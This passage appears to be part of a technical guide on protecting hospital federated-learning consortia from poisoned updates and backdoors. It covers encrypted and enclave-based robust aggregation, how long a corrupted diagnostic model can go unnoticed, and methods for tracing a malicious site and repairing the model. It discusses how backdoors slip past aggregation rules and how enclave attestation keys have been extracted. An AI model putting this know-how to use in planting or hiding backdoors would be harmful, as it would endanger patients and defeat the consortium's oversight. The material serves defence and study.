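| FLTrust | 26 MB | 263 MB |
| Trimmed mean | 61 MB | 2.3 GB |
| Krum | 110 MB | 13.0 GB |

Krum and the trimmed mean compare pairs of sites, so they suit small consortia better than large ones. If traffic grows in proportion to the model's size, Krum would need about 29 GB per round for ten hospitals training the brain-scan model.

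Kasyap and colleagues report that checking a cap on an update's length takes about 1 second for a model with 818,000 parameters, against 4,742 seconds for RoFL. The comparison is not quite fair, because the RoFL figure matches the time its slowest version added to secure aggregation in tests by Lycklama and colleagues. The RoFL version that uses random samples, which caps each parameter rather than the update's length, added 233 seconds.

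When up to 40% of participants attacked, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed close to its normal level of about 90%. One of the two attacks was a backdoor, but overall accuracy does not show whether a backdoor worked. Encryption also does not fix the aggregation rules' other weaknesses, such as Krum's tendency to ignore honest sites with unusual data.

The system is meant to keep updates private as long as one server is honest, but its FLTrust version may reveal more than it should. In that version, the servers decrypt, for every parameter, the product of $r$, the site's change and the server's own change. The server can divide by its own change, which leaves the site's update multiplied by $r$, a single unknown number. Kasyap and colleagues add random offsets, but these must be too small to change the order of the values. This hides the update's length but apparently reveals its direction, which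 was all that the membership-inference attack on the brain-scan model needed. Kasyap and colleagues offer a proof of confidentiality, but a consortium should still ask a cryptographer to examine this step before using it.

Independent servers can also be hard to find. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set up servers that would not collude, even with an outside non-profit running one. Hospitals may find it easier, since two competing hospitals could each run a server. *ByzSecAgg* needs only one server, because the sites compute on secret shares of one another's updates.

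### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's operator cannot read. Before sending anything, each site asks for an attestation, a statement signed with a key built into the chip, that identifies the program in the enclave. If it is the program the members agreed on, the site encrypts its update so that only the enclave can read it. The program can then decrypt the updates, run a median or any screening test on them, and release only the new model and any alarms. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) cites SEAR as a robust aggregation system of this type.

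This avoids slow encrypted calculation, but memory can be a constraint. Early versions of Intel's SGX enclaves had about 128 MB of protected memory. One update to the brain-scan model takes 107 MB at four bytes per parameter, so a program on such a chip would have to process five hospitals' updates in slices. Newer server chips have far more protected memory.

The members have to trust the chip maker, the agreed program and whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted secrets from SGX enclaves, including the keys that sign attestations. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack used a device attached to the computer's memory to obtain such keys from newer Intel and AMD systems. Someone with these keys can fake an attestation and trick the sites into sending their updates to an unprotected program. The coordinating hospital should not see the updates, but it is best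 placed to attack the hardware if it keeps the machine in its own server room. Renting the machine from a cloud provider that no member controls reduces this risk.

### An inspector trusted by contract

A consortium can also let one organisation read the updates and forbid it by contract from sharing them. That organisation can then apply any robust aggregation rule or screening test without special cryptography. Federated systems that train on phones lack this option because millions of users cannot negotiate a contract with an inspector.

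Small consortia already have legal agreements and a trusted coordinator, which are most of what this requires. The inspector should preferably not be a hospital, because the membership-inference attack requires a patient's original scans, which a hospital may have. A contract can limit how long the inspector keeps updates and require a record of who looked at them. If the inspector breaks these terms, the members can seek damages but cannot make the information secret again.

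The members may also want evidence that the inspector treats them equally. Lesaignoux and colleagues designed a system in which the organisation that combines the updates reads them and proves to everyone else that it followed the agreed rule.

1. Each site sends its update to the inspector and publishes commitments to it on a board from which nobody can delete entries.
2. The inspector calculates the cosine similarity between each update and the average of all updates, after scaling them to the same length.
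3. It excludes updates below an agreed threshold and averages the others at their original length.
4. It publishes proofs that it included every submission in the test, applied the threshold correctly and calculated the average correctly.

Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the updates or learning which sites the inspector excluded. The proofs do not show whether the exclusion rule was a good one. A greatly enlarged update in a normal direction would pass, so a consortium would have to add a cap on update size.

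Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten characters, artificial tabular data and tweets, with 10% to 40% of participants malicious and six kinds of attack.

| Rule | Average loss of accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| FLAegis (their earlier method, too complex to prove efficiently) | 1.8 points |
| Provable cosine rule | 2.7 points |
| Median | 2.8 points |
| Krum | 4.1 points |

The median lost less accuracy than the new rule on two of the three tasks, so the new rule is not clearly better. However, an inspector can prove the new rule with less computation, because a median requires sorting. The tests used attacks meant to cause general damage, so the results don't show how well either rule resists backdoors.

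The prototype created and checked proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For 100 sites and 100,000 parameters, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate 108 seconds to create the proofs and 9 seconds to check them. For a model ten times as large, they estimate 147 and 86 seconds. The 147-second estimate looks too low, because in the prototype the time to create the main proofs grew in proportion to the model's size.

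### What the common toolkits support

Flower, NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL are open-source toolkits for running federated training. The table shows features they had by 2025, and later releases may have added others. Proof systems such as RoFL were still separate research prototypes.

| Toolkit | Robust rules | Protection for individual updates |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | Median, trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan | Secure aggregation with masks |
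| NVIDIA FLARE | Members can write their own | Homomorphic encryption, with which the server adds up encrypted updates |
| OpenFL | Median, geometric median | Can run the server in an SGX enclave |

A toolkit may let users turn on a median and secure aggregation together, but the median then has no effect because it receives only the combined update. The encryption in NVIDIA FLARE supports sums and averages, but not the sorting that a median requires. An enclave avoids this conflict because the program inside it can read each update, so a consortium that wants both protections could run OpenFL's median there.

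Members can test their own set-up by adding a parameter that has no effect on the model's output. One site sends an extreme value for it, and the others send zero. With five equal sites, a working median leaves the parameter at zero, while averaging moves it by a fifth of the extreme value. The test is worth repeating after every software upgrade.

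## Estimating how long a corrupted model goes unnoticed

Some corrupted updates will get past the combining rule, the screening and the validation tests, and the model that contains them will go into use. Detection delay is the time from the first corrupted update until someone recognises the problem. It has five parts, and a measure that shortens one may not shorten the others.

### From the first bad update to the first suspicion

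The delay starts during training, because a corrupted update may need many rounds to change any test result. In the earlier sketch of poisoned samples, a site with 20% of the weight would get halfway to a full backdoor in 7 rounds, and a site with 2% would need 69. A test result can also get worse and then recover. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reran published attacks under more realistic conditions and found that their success became unstable, so a test in the final round alone is a poor guide. However, the paper simulated large systems of devices, and a consortium member can poison the model more steadily. The paper also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and listed a defence against poisoning for only three.

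The next part of the delay is the time until release. If a consortium spends three months validating a finished model, the delay grows by three months, but no patient is harmed in that time because nobody is using the model yet. If the consortium instead puts each round's model straight into use, a corrupted model can harm patients immediately.

After the model is released, enough affected cases have to occur before anyone can notice the error. An error on every chest scan would show within days, while an error on one rare type of tumour may take months at a single hospital.

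Checking a model's predictions also has to wait until the true outcomes are known. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Staff typically learned within 1 to 3 days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, and within 3 to 14 days whether a patient had sepsis. Complications after a scan took 7 to 30 days to appear in the records, and confirmed diagnoses in specialist clinics took 2 to 8 weeks. A missed tumour can take much longer to discover, because the hospital may learn of it only when the patient returns with symptoms.

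Finally, someone has to suspect the model instead of the patients or the scanner. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiology model that misses early lung cancers mainly in certain demographic groups. In their scenario, doctors attribute the missed cancers to a familiar inequality in care, and years pass before anyone traces them to the model.

This last stage is hard to shorten because innocent explanations are often correct. All four of Kopanitsa's systems got worse after release, although nobody had changed the models. The sepsis system's calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.69, where 1 means that predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too cautious. The decline was most strongly associated with missing input data. A hospital that sees its model deteriorate will therefore reasonably check its data feeds first.

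A radiologist who notices that the model has missed several tumours cannot check another hospital's archive for similar tumours that were mislabelled. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) argues that this lack of access makes poisoning harder to detect.

### The estimates of Abtahi and colleagues

Abtahi and colleagues estimate the delay for several kinds of system.

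| Situation | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Poisoned health care models in general | Commonly 6 to 12 months |
| Models with a backdoor that pass standard validation | 6 to 24 months |
| One compromised site among 20 to 50 in a pathology network | More than 1 year |
| Models trained across the European Health Data Space | 12 to 24 months |
| Organ allocation | 3 to 5 years |

These figures, like the scenarios behind them, are expert judgement. The pathology estimate has medium confidence, which on the paper's scale means support from similar studies in related fields. The two studies cited for it examined simulated attacks, and neither followed a model in clinical use. The range of 12 to 24 months also appears in the paper's list of limitations as an assumption behind its projections of harm, but this repetition adds no evidence for the range.

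Abtahi and colleagues are inconsistent about robust aggregation. They call it inadequate against sophisticated attacks, and the corrupted updates in their pathology scenario get past it, yet in their table of defences they list it as the primary defence for that scenario. Both statements can hold if robust aggregation limits the damage without stopping a skilled attacker, but then a consortium still needs another way to notice the attack.

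### What anyone has measured

A search found no confirmed malicious attacks on working federations and no measurement of how long a corrupted update went unnoticed in one. In *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues (2025) promise documented incidents from health care, finance and other fields, but their abstract names none. The glioblastoma team found the faulty outlines from Site 48 only after training had ended, but those were a mistake rather than an attack.

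The closest malicious case happened inside a single company. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of AI models. According to TechNode (2024), the company later alleged in a lawsuit that the intern had tampered with a project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August, at most three months after the first alleged tampering. It could examine its own code and machines, whereas the coordinator of a hospital consortium cannot examine those at a member's site.

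Recalls of medical devices give some idea of how long ordinary faults last. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of these, 43 were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. For the middle half of the recalled devices, the interval was 263 to 1,092 days. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 182 recalls of 60 devices and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

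The median of 15 months falls within the range that Abtahi and colleagues suggest for Europe, but it does not confirm their estimate. The interval starts at authorisation, so the true delay would be shorter if a later software change introduced the fault. But the figures leave out faults that nobody has found yet. Many of the recalls also had nothing to do with a model's answers. In Ren and colleagues' data, only 10 of the 43 recalled devices had reports of wrong or unexpected output.

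### How many cases it takes to notice

Without measurements, a consortium can still calculate part of its own delay. Suppose a corrupted update raises the share of a rare tumour subtype that the model misses from 10% to 50%. A hospital checks the model on eight patients who turned out to have the subtype, and raises an alarm if the model missed three or more. With a miss rate of $q$, the probability of an alarm is

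$$P(\text{alarm}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{8}{k}\,q^{k}(1-q)^{8-k}$$

This gives about 4% for a sound model ($q = 0.1$) and 86% for the corrupted one ($q = 0.5$).

A hospital with two such patients a month needs four months to see eight. If it takes another six months to learn which patients had the tumour, the alarm comes ten months after release. Twenty hospitals of the same size see 40 such patients a month, so together they reach eight in about six days, but they still have to wait six months for the outcomes.

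How much pooling helps therefore depends on how quickly the outcomes arrive.

| Time until the outcome is known | One site alone | Twenty sites pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 months | 9 days |
| 8 weeks | 6 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 28 months | 24 months |

Limits on pooling lengthen the wait for enough cases, but not the time a tumour takes to become apparent. They can also lengthen the last stage, because a hospital that sees only its own misses may blame its scanner, whereas the same misses at ten hospitals with different scanners point to their shared model.

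The calculation also gives a rough check on the estimate for the pathology network. With six months of follow-up, the delay at an isolated hospital exceeds a year if the hospital sees fewer than 16 cases of the subtype a year. Many hospitals see fewer cases of a rare cancer than that, so a delay of more than a year is plausible when each site monitors alone. If the sites pool their outcomes, the threshold is 16 cases a year across all of them, so the delay would exceed a year only for an extremely rare cancer. In both cases, the total delay also includes the time to train and release the model and the time before anyone suspects it.

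Milder damage is much harder to notice. If the miss rate rises only to 20%, detecting the change with similar reliability takes roughly 90 cases. One hospital would need almost four years to see that many, and twenty together would need a little over two months, again plus follow-up time. A robust combining rule that weakens an attack can therefore make it last longer. At the isolated hospital, the milder fault would cause about ten extra misses before the alarm, compared with about eight for the severe one, because it would go unnoticed five times as long.

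All these figures assume that someone is counting misses for the right subtype and that every miss is eventually discovered. If half the patients with missed tumours go to a different hospital for treatment, the first hospital never learns of many of the errors. If the errors depend on a secret trigger, nobody knows which group of patients to count.

### Pooling the outcomes

Hospitals can pool their outcomes as they pool validation results, by reporting counts instead of patient records. The masking protocol that hides model updates can also add up these counts, so the coordinator sees only the totals. But the totals do not show whether the misses come from one hospital or all of them, and knowing this helps distinguish a faulty scanner from a faulty model. A consortium that uses masking could reveal each hospital's counts after an alarm if its members have agreed to this in advance.

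Twenty hospitals would do better to test once a month on all 40 cases, with an alarm at 12 misses, than to run the eight-case test every time they reach eight cases. The eight-case test would run about 60 times a year, and a sound model would set off two or three false alarms in that time. The monthly test takes about three weeks longer than the six days the eight-case test needs, but it has a more than 99% chance of detecting the rise in the miss rate to 50% and would produce fewer than one false alarm a century with a sound model.

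*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospitals set warning and stop thresholds in advance. A hospital investigates after a warning and may suspend the model after a more serious result. In the eight-case test, three misses could trigger a warning and five could trigger a stop. A sound model misses five or more cases in about one test in 2,300, while the corrupted model does so in 36% of tests.

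Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that many AI tools in radiology have limited mechanisms for monitoring their performance after deployment.

In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs and late data appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration, and the software could measure both as soon as it made a prediction, without waiting for outcomes. These signals would not reveal a corrupted update, which changes the model's parameters but not the data feed. But if misses rise while the inputs remain complete and on time, the hospital can rule out missing or late data, a common cause, and look at the model sooner.

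Calibration also gave earlier warning than AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk that hospitals often monitor. In the first six months of use, the sepsis system's AUC fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, while its calibration slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86. However, hospitals can check calibration only once they know patients' outcomes, and a backdoor that affects a handful of patients would barely change calibration.

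### Comparing the model with earlier versions

A hospital can run the new model and an older version on the same scans and have a radiologist look at the cases where the models disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose doing this with the current version and the two before it, and suggest looking for disagreements concentrated in particular groups of patients.

If the old version of the model misses 10% of cases of the rare subtype and the new one misses 50%, they will disagree on at least three of eight such cases on average. The disagreement appears on the day of the scan, so if a radiologist can see the tumour on a second look, the hospital does not have to wait six months for the patient to fall ill. The comparison also works if the hospital does not know the trigger, provided the older version predates the backdoor and patients' scans contain the trigger.

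Abtahi and colleagues give no evidence that the method works in hospitals. In the closest test, BaFFLe, participants compared each new model with earlier ones and caught sudden backdoors in simulated training, but they made these comparisons before the model was released. Medical practice and equipment also change, so an uncorrupted new version will give different results from an old one on some cases. If the consortium releases a version every month, the oldest of the three versions is only two months old and may already contain a slowly growing fault. Keeping the first released version as well would help detect gradual corruption, but not a fault already present in that version.

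### Comparing independently built models

Models with different designs and training data are unlikely to share a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues therefore propose detecting poisoning with MEDLEY, a system that runs several models on each case and shows doctors where the models disagree. Each hospital would record how often the models normally disagree and then look for unusual increases, for example in one demographic group.

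MEDLEY began as a way to preserve minority opinions in diagnosis. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) describes a test with more than 30 language models on 12 invented cases. In each case, between 48% and 95% of the models agreed on the diagnosis, and agreement was lowest for rare or regional diseases. This is a drawback for detecting poisoning, because the models would disagree most about rare diseases even when none is corrupted. The test included no real patients or poisoned models, and the later paper marks every proposed use against poisoning as unvalidated.

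Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the general idea in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They trained five models of different designs to detect bleeding in the brain and used them to check a commercial detector on 2,919 CT scans.

| Commercial detector | At least one of the five models disagreed | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|
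| Wrong | 454 | 138 |
| Right | 848 | 1,479 |

At least one model disagreed with 77% of the detector's errors. But if they reviewed every disagreement, radiologists would re-read 45% of all scans, and only about a third of those reviews would uncover an error. Fang and colleagues therefore set stricter thresholds. Even with these, when only 5% of patients had a bleed, the false-alarm rate for scans the detector had called negative (1.4%) exceeded the relative gain in accuracy (0.41%). The errors that all five models shared mostly involved very small bleeds or features that looked very similar to one.

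Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to notice when the detector changes, but they did not test this or use a poisoned model. Their figures show that tracking only the overall rate would not be enough. If a backdoor affected 1% of scans and all five models disagreed on every one, the share of scans with any disagreement would rise by about half a percentage point. On 3,000 scans, chance alone typically shifts that share by 0.9 points, so the hospital would have to track disagreement separately for each group of patients.

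A consortium also has to find independent models. For federated learning, Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing the local models of different institutions, but these all start from the shared model and can inherit its backdoor. A hospital could train a separate model on only its own records. But in Fang and colleagues' experiment, error detection generally improved with more training data up to about 10,000 scans, which is more than many hospitals could label for one task.

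### Releasing to a few sites first

A consortium can also give a new model to a few hospitals and wait for their results before releasing it to the rest. Abtahi and colleagues include staged deployment in their defence framework but did not test it. Ren and colleagues suggest that a controlled introduction with closer monitoring may suit new devices that lack robust evidence, but they did not compare staged with full release either.

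In the worked example, staged release makes detection slightly slower but greatly reduces the harm. The next table compares releasing the corrupted model to all twenty hospitals with releasing it to four. In both cases, the hospitals pool their outcomes and the first test raises the alarm.

| | Release to 20 sites | Release to 4 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Time to see eight cases | 6 days | 1 month |
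| Time until the alarm, with six months of follow-up | 6.2 months | 7 months |
| Patients with the subtype by then | 248 | 56 |
| Extra missed tumours | 99 | 22 |

The other sixteen hospitals have to wait seven months for the new model. If it is sound and better than the old one, their patients go without that benefit in the meantime. A one-month trial would catch faults that show up quickly, such as a jump in wrong predictions about who will need intensive care, but it would end long before anyone knew about the missed tumours.

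The first group should include the hospitals that treat the subtype most often, because four hospitals that rarely see it could take a year to collect eight cases. It should also include hospitals with different scanners, so that staff can tell whether an error comes from the equipment or the model.

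## Tracing the source and repairing the model

Once hospitals suspect their shared model, they have to protect patients before anyone knows what caused the fault. A workable order is:

1. Stop distributing the model and tell every site to stop using it.
2. Return to the last good version.
3. Find the source.
4. Remove its influence.
5. Test the repaired model.
6. Readmit the site or expel it.

### Going back to a good version

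*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that a server may not be able to simply roll back to an earlier model, because it does not know in which round the attack began. If staff have collected cases that the model gets wrong, the coordinator can run them through the model saved from each round to find when the error appeared. With 100 saved models, testing them all takes little computing for a few dozen cases. A binary search would need only seven tests, but it is less safe because a backdoor can fade and return.

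The consortium should go back further than the round in which the error became visible, because the first corrupted update may have arrived many rounds earlier. If a site has used the wrong unit of measurement since round one, no saved version is clean, and the hospitals have to return to whatever they used before the model.

### What to save beforehand

| Record | What it is for | What the consortium loses without it |
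|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model from each round | Finding when the fault began and going back | Any starting point except the beginning |
| Each site's update, signed with the site's key | Tracing the fault and reconstructing the training | Tracing without further training runs |
| Who took part in each round, with software versions and record counts | Comparing rounds with and without a site, and linking a fault to an upgrade | Evidence of what changed and when |
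| Test scores by site and round | Finding sites whose data disagree with the model | Everything that an average hides |

*Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* (Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues, 2025) describes a real federation that kept only the final round's weights. The federation trained a model on MRI scans held by the drug company Roche and two academic centres, in Switzerland and Germany. All three sites took part in each of the 50 rounds.

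The team tracked each site's training and validation losses, which might have revealed a problem. But the team would have had no earlier model to return to and no updates to examine. It could have found the source only by checking the sites' data or by retraining without each site in turn. Leaving out the Swiss centre would have removed 247 of the 380 training cases.

Bujotzek and colleagues recommend saving copies of the model to restart runs that fail when a site goes offline. They also found that poor error logs made faults harder to fix.

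Storing the updates is cheap. The brain-scan model's updates take 107 MB each, so 20 sites produce 214 GB over 100 rounds, and the shared models add 11 GB. Saving only every tenth round reduces the total to about 23 GB. Privacy is a bigger concern, because an intruder who breaks into the server later could use the stored updates to test whether a patient was in the training data. The consortium should encrypt the updates and set a date for deleting them. If a fault can go unnoticed for two years, the updates should be kept for at least that long.

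### Tracing a wrong answer through stored updates

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed FLForensics, which starts from a single wrong answer found after release. For each site, it adds up how far the site's updates pushed the model towards that answer:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t\in\Omega}\alpha_t\,\nabla\ell(x,y;w_t)^\top\Delta_i^t$$

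Here $x$ is the case, $y$ is the wrong answer, $\Omega$ is the set of saved rounds, $\alpha_t$ is the server's step size, and $\ell$ is an error measure that falls as the model becomes more likely to answer $y$. Suppose the gradient of $\ell$ for two parameters is (−2, 1) and the step size is 1. A site with the update (0.03, 0.01) scores 0.05, so it pushed the model towards the wrong answer, while a site with the update (−0.01, 0.02) scores −0.04, so it pushed the model away from that answer.

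Honest sites can also score high. If the wrong answer is "healthy", a screening clinic with mostly healthy patients pushes the model towards "healthy" on every case. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, $s_i'$, using the same answer but a random input. The clinic scores high on both, while an attacker scores high only on the first.

Jia and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. With the first score alone, the method wrongly flagged 9 or 10 of the 80 honest participants, depending on the attack. With both scores, it wrongly flagged almost none, though it missed two attackers in one of the three attacks. On all five datasets, it wrongly flagged at most 4% of honest participants.

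These results apply only when an attack caused the wrong answer. The method groups participants with similar scores, selects the groups with a positive average $s_i$, and flags as malicious those whose ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is no higher than the ratio for all the selected groups combined. At least one group always meets that condition, because the groups' ratios cannot all exceed the combined ratio. In a test with a trigger too small to work, the method flagged 10 honest participants and none of the 20 attackers. Jia and colleagues propose an additional check for whether an attack caused the error, and a consortium should run it before looking for the attacker.

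Five hospitals are too few for this kind of grouping, but the coordinator can still calculate their ten scores and use them to decide whose records to check first.

### Tracing when updates are masked

A server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot calculate these scores, but it can compare rounds that a site joined with rounds it missed. Let $y_t$ be the change in a test result during round $t$, such as the share of rare tumours missed, and let $z_{it}$ be 1 if site $i$ took part and 0 if it did not:

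$$y_t = a + \sum_i c_i z_{it} + \text{noise}$$

The coefficient $c_i$ is the change in $y_t$ when site $i$ takes part. Suppose $y_t$ varies by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the bad site adds one point whenever it takes part. If the site missed 10 of 100 rounds, the standard error of the comparison is $\sqrt{1/10 + 1/90} \approx 0.33$ points, a third of the site's effect. If it missed only two rounds, the standard error is 0.71 points, and the effect could easily be due to chance.

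If every site joins every round, as in the multiple-sclerosis federation, $z_{it}$ is always 1 and no calculation can separate one site's effect from another's. A consortium can avoid this by planning absences. If 20 sites take turns sitting out, one per round, each site misses 5 of 100 rounds and the standard error is 0.46 points. An estimate that precise can suggest which sites to investigate, but it isn't strong enough evidence to accuse one.

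Running the same round twice, with and without the suspect, gives a clearer answer but exposes the suspect's update, which the masks are meant to hide. In the earlier example, the five updates add up to −0.60 and the four honest ones to 0.40, so the server can subtract the second sum from the first and recover the suspect's update of −1.00.

A slower method is to train new models from different random starting parameters, leaving out half of the remaining suspect sites each time. If the fault disappears, the source is among the sites left out. This finds a single source among 20 sites in at most five runs, provided the fault appears whenever the source takes part.

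Members could also agree in advance to unmask one site's message after an alarm. Enough sites could do this by combining their secret shares, but the software would have to allow it and keep messages and shares that it normally discards.

### Three kinds of repair

The most reliable repair is to train a new model without the suspected site. This excludes the site's own updates and their influence on the updates other sites computed from the shared model. If the consortium knows when the first corrupted update arrived, it can resume from a copy saved before then instead of starting again.

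FedRecover reconstructs the training from stored updates. It starts a new model without the bad site and estimates what the other sites would have sent:

$$\hat g_i^t = \bar g_i^t + \tilde H_i^t(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

Here $\bar g_i^t$ is the gradient that site $i$ originally reported, and $\hat w_t - \bar w_t$ is the difference between the new model and the old one in that round. The matrix $\tilde H_i^t$ estimates how the gradient changes with the parameters. To stop errors from building up, the sites calculate real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. They also do so whenever an estimate is unusually large.

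Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on handwritten digits with 100 participants, 40 of whom had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1%, and both models misread 7% of ordinary digits. FedRecover saved the participants 88% of the work of full retraining. Reusing the old updates without correction produced a model that did little better than guessing.

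That saving would probably be smaller for hospitals. The test ran for 2,000 rounds, with one small batch of records per participant in each round. When participants trained on more than about 30 batches per round, full retraining needed fewer rounds than FedRecover. The multiple-sclerosis federation used 250 batches per round.

The third kind of repair, federated unlearning, tries to remove one participant's contribution from the finished model. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, do this by deleting connections:

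1. The server averages the honest sites' models from the last round, and separately averages the bad sites' models.
2. It finds the parameters where the two averages differ most, giving more importance to parameters with large values.
3. It sets the top 5% to 10% of these to zero in the honest average.
4. The remaining sites train for a few more rounds to restore accuracy.

In a test with five participants, two of them malicious, and uneven data, the repair reduced a backdoor's success rate from 93% to 5%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75% to 73%. The repair took two rounds, compared with 40 for retraining. None of the tests had only one malicious participant.

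*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes FAUN, a method that repairs a poisoned model using the malicious participants' last ten updates and a small clean dataset. The researchers compared several repair methods after removing the six of 20 participants that had planted a backdoor in a digit classifier.

| Repair | Backdoor success afterwards | Accuracy | Time |
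|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 seconds |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 seconds |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 seconds |

FedRecover took longer than retraining here. It reduces the sites' work, but the server has to calculate all the estimates. FAUN's results are good, but its text describes reversing the bad sites' updates, while its published formula applies them again in the same direction. A consortium should resolve this contradiction before using FAUN.

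### What a repair costs for 20 sites

Suppose a consortium of 20 sites removes one after 100 rounds of one hour each. The table shows how many times the other 19 sites have to train.

| Repair | Records needed | Rounds | Local training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start | None | 100 | 1,900 |
| Continuing from a clean copy of round 60 | Model copies | 40 | 760 |
| FedRecover | All models and updates | 32 or more | 608 or more |
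| FAUN, with as many rounds as in its test | The bad site's last ten updates and clean data | 50 | 950 |
| FedUP | All sites' models from the last round | 5 to 10 | 95 to 190 |

FedRecover's figure comes from its default settings of 20 rounds at the start, 5 at the end and 7 in between. Unusually large estimates would add more rounds. FedUP's figure is based on the paper's upper limit, which is the number of retraining rounds multiplied by the share of parameters deleted.

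Storage and any changes to the original training also add overhead. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (2026) therefore counts data traffic and computation over both training and unlearning, since some methods look efficient only when the original training is left out.

Full retraining takes 100 hours, or about four days. That is short compared with the months for which a corrupted model may go unnoticed, so most hospital consortia should retrain and use an older model in the meantime. Faster repairs matter more for runs such as the drug companies' OpenFold3 training, which lasted almost ten weeks.

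### Whether the backdoor is really gone

Recent tests of unlearning mostly find that backdoors disappear. *HermesHFL* (2026) poisoned all 200 of one participant's training examples for a model that sorts bank customers' questions. The backdoor worked 90% to 100% of the time before unlearning and less than 1% of the time in the four rounds measured from then on. In a comparison run without unlearning, it still worked 100% of the time at the end. A faded backdoor can return, so four rounds is a short follow-up.

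*Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) found that a repaired model responded to the trigger about as rarely as a retrained one. The paper also compared the two models' parameters, which is a useful second check because a repair might suppress a backdoor without removing it.

A backdoor is also relatively easy to remove. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) explains that backdoor examples typically conflict with the other sites' data, so ordinary training by those sites helps erase them. With mislabelled cases of a rare tumour, the other sites may have no conflicting data. Tests of NoT, a method that reverses the sign of some of a model's parameters, show the difference. NoT removed the backdoors in the tests by Romandini and colleagues, but in *FedCARE* (2026) a model treated with it still had 54% accuracy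 on material it should have forgotten.

A consortium should test the repaired model on the cases it originally got wrong, on every rare category and on patients from each remaining site, and repeat the tests after further training. If the consortium does not know the trigger, a clean test result is weak evidence that the repair worked, and retraining is the safer choice.

### Malice, mistakes and unusual patients

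A high influence score or an odd update does not show why a site's data differ. A valid signature shows only that someone, possibly an intruder, used the site's key. The following checks help distinguish between possible causes.

| Check | Unusual patients | Mistake | Deliberate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare labels with the original records | Labels are correct | Errors often share a date, machine or member of staff | Errors favour a particular outcome, or there are none because the attacker altered only the update |
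| Repeat the training from the saved model | Gives nearly the same update | Gives nearly the same update, unless the software was at fault | Gives a different update if the attacker altered it |
| Read the access and software logs | Nothing relevant | An upgrade or new export script | Unexplained logins or edits |

The second check requires the site to have kept the exact data and random settings from that round. None of the checks is conclusive alone, because a careful insider can make deliberate mislabelling look like a clerical error.

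The site's own staff should retrieve the records, because they already have lawful access. An independent specialist can then label a de-identified sample without seeing the existing labels. Technical staff may also need to visit the site. Bujotzek and colleagues signed contracts that let the platform's engineers work on site, and they found that long video troubleshooting sessions were the least effective of their solutions.

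Removing an honest site can do harm that barely shows in the overall score. When Romandini and colleagues removed one honest participant out of ten by mistake, the model's accuracy on that participant's data fell from 91% to 80%, while overall accuracy fell by one point. Some of the 11-point drop is harmless, because the model had partly memorised those training images. But if a hospital has rare cases, the consortium should test the model on held-out data from that hospital before concluding that its removal did no harm.

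### Isolating a site and letting it return

A site's exclusion doesn't have to be permanent. *Orbital learning* (Chakshu and Nithiarasu, 2024) describes a system that sorts sites into groups, called orbits, whose members share part of a model. A central node trains a reference model on a public dataset and measures how closely each site's parameters correlate with it. If a site differs too much from its group's average, the system moves it to another group.

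In one experiment, six simulated sites each had 3,000 heart recordings, and two of the sites had shuffled labels. The system isolated both in separate orbits throughout, which protected the other four. Chakshu and Nithiarasu suggest staff could correct the labels and then reintroduce the sites, but they did not test this.

The system also separates honest sites from one another. When the six sites had correct labels but patients of different ages, it placed them in three orbits. Isolation should therefore prompt a check of the site's records, and the other members should not treat it as proof of wrongdoing.

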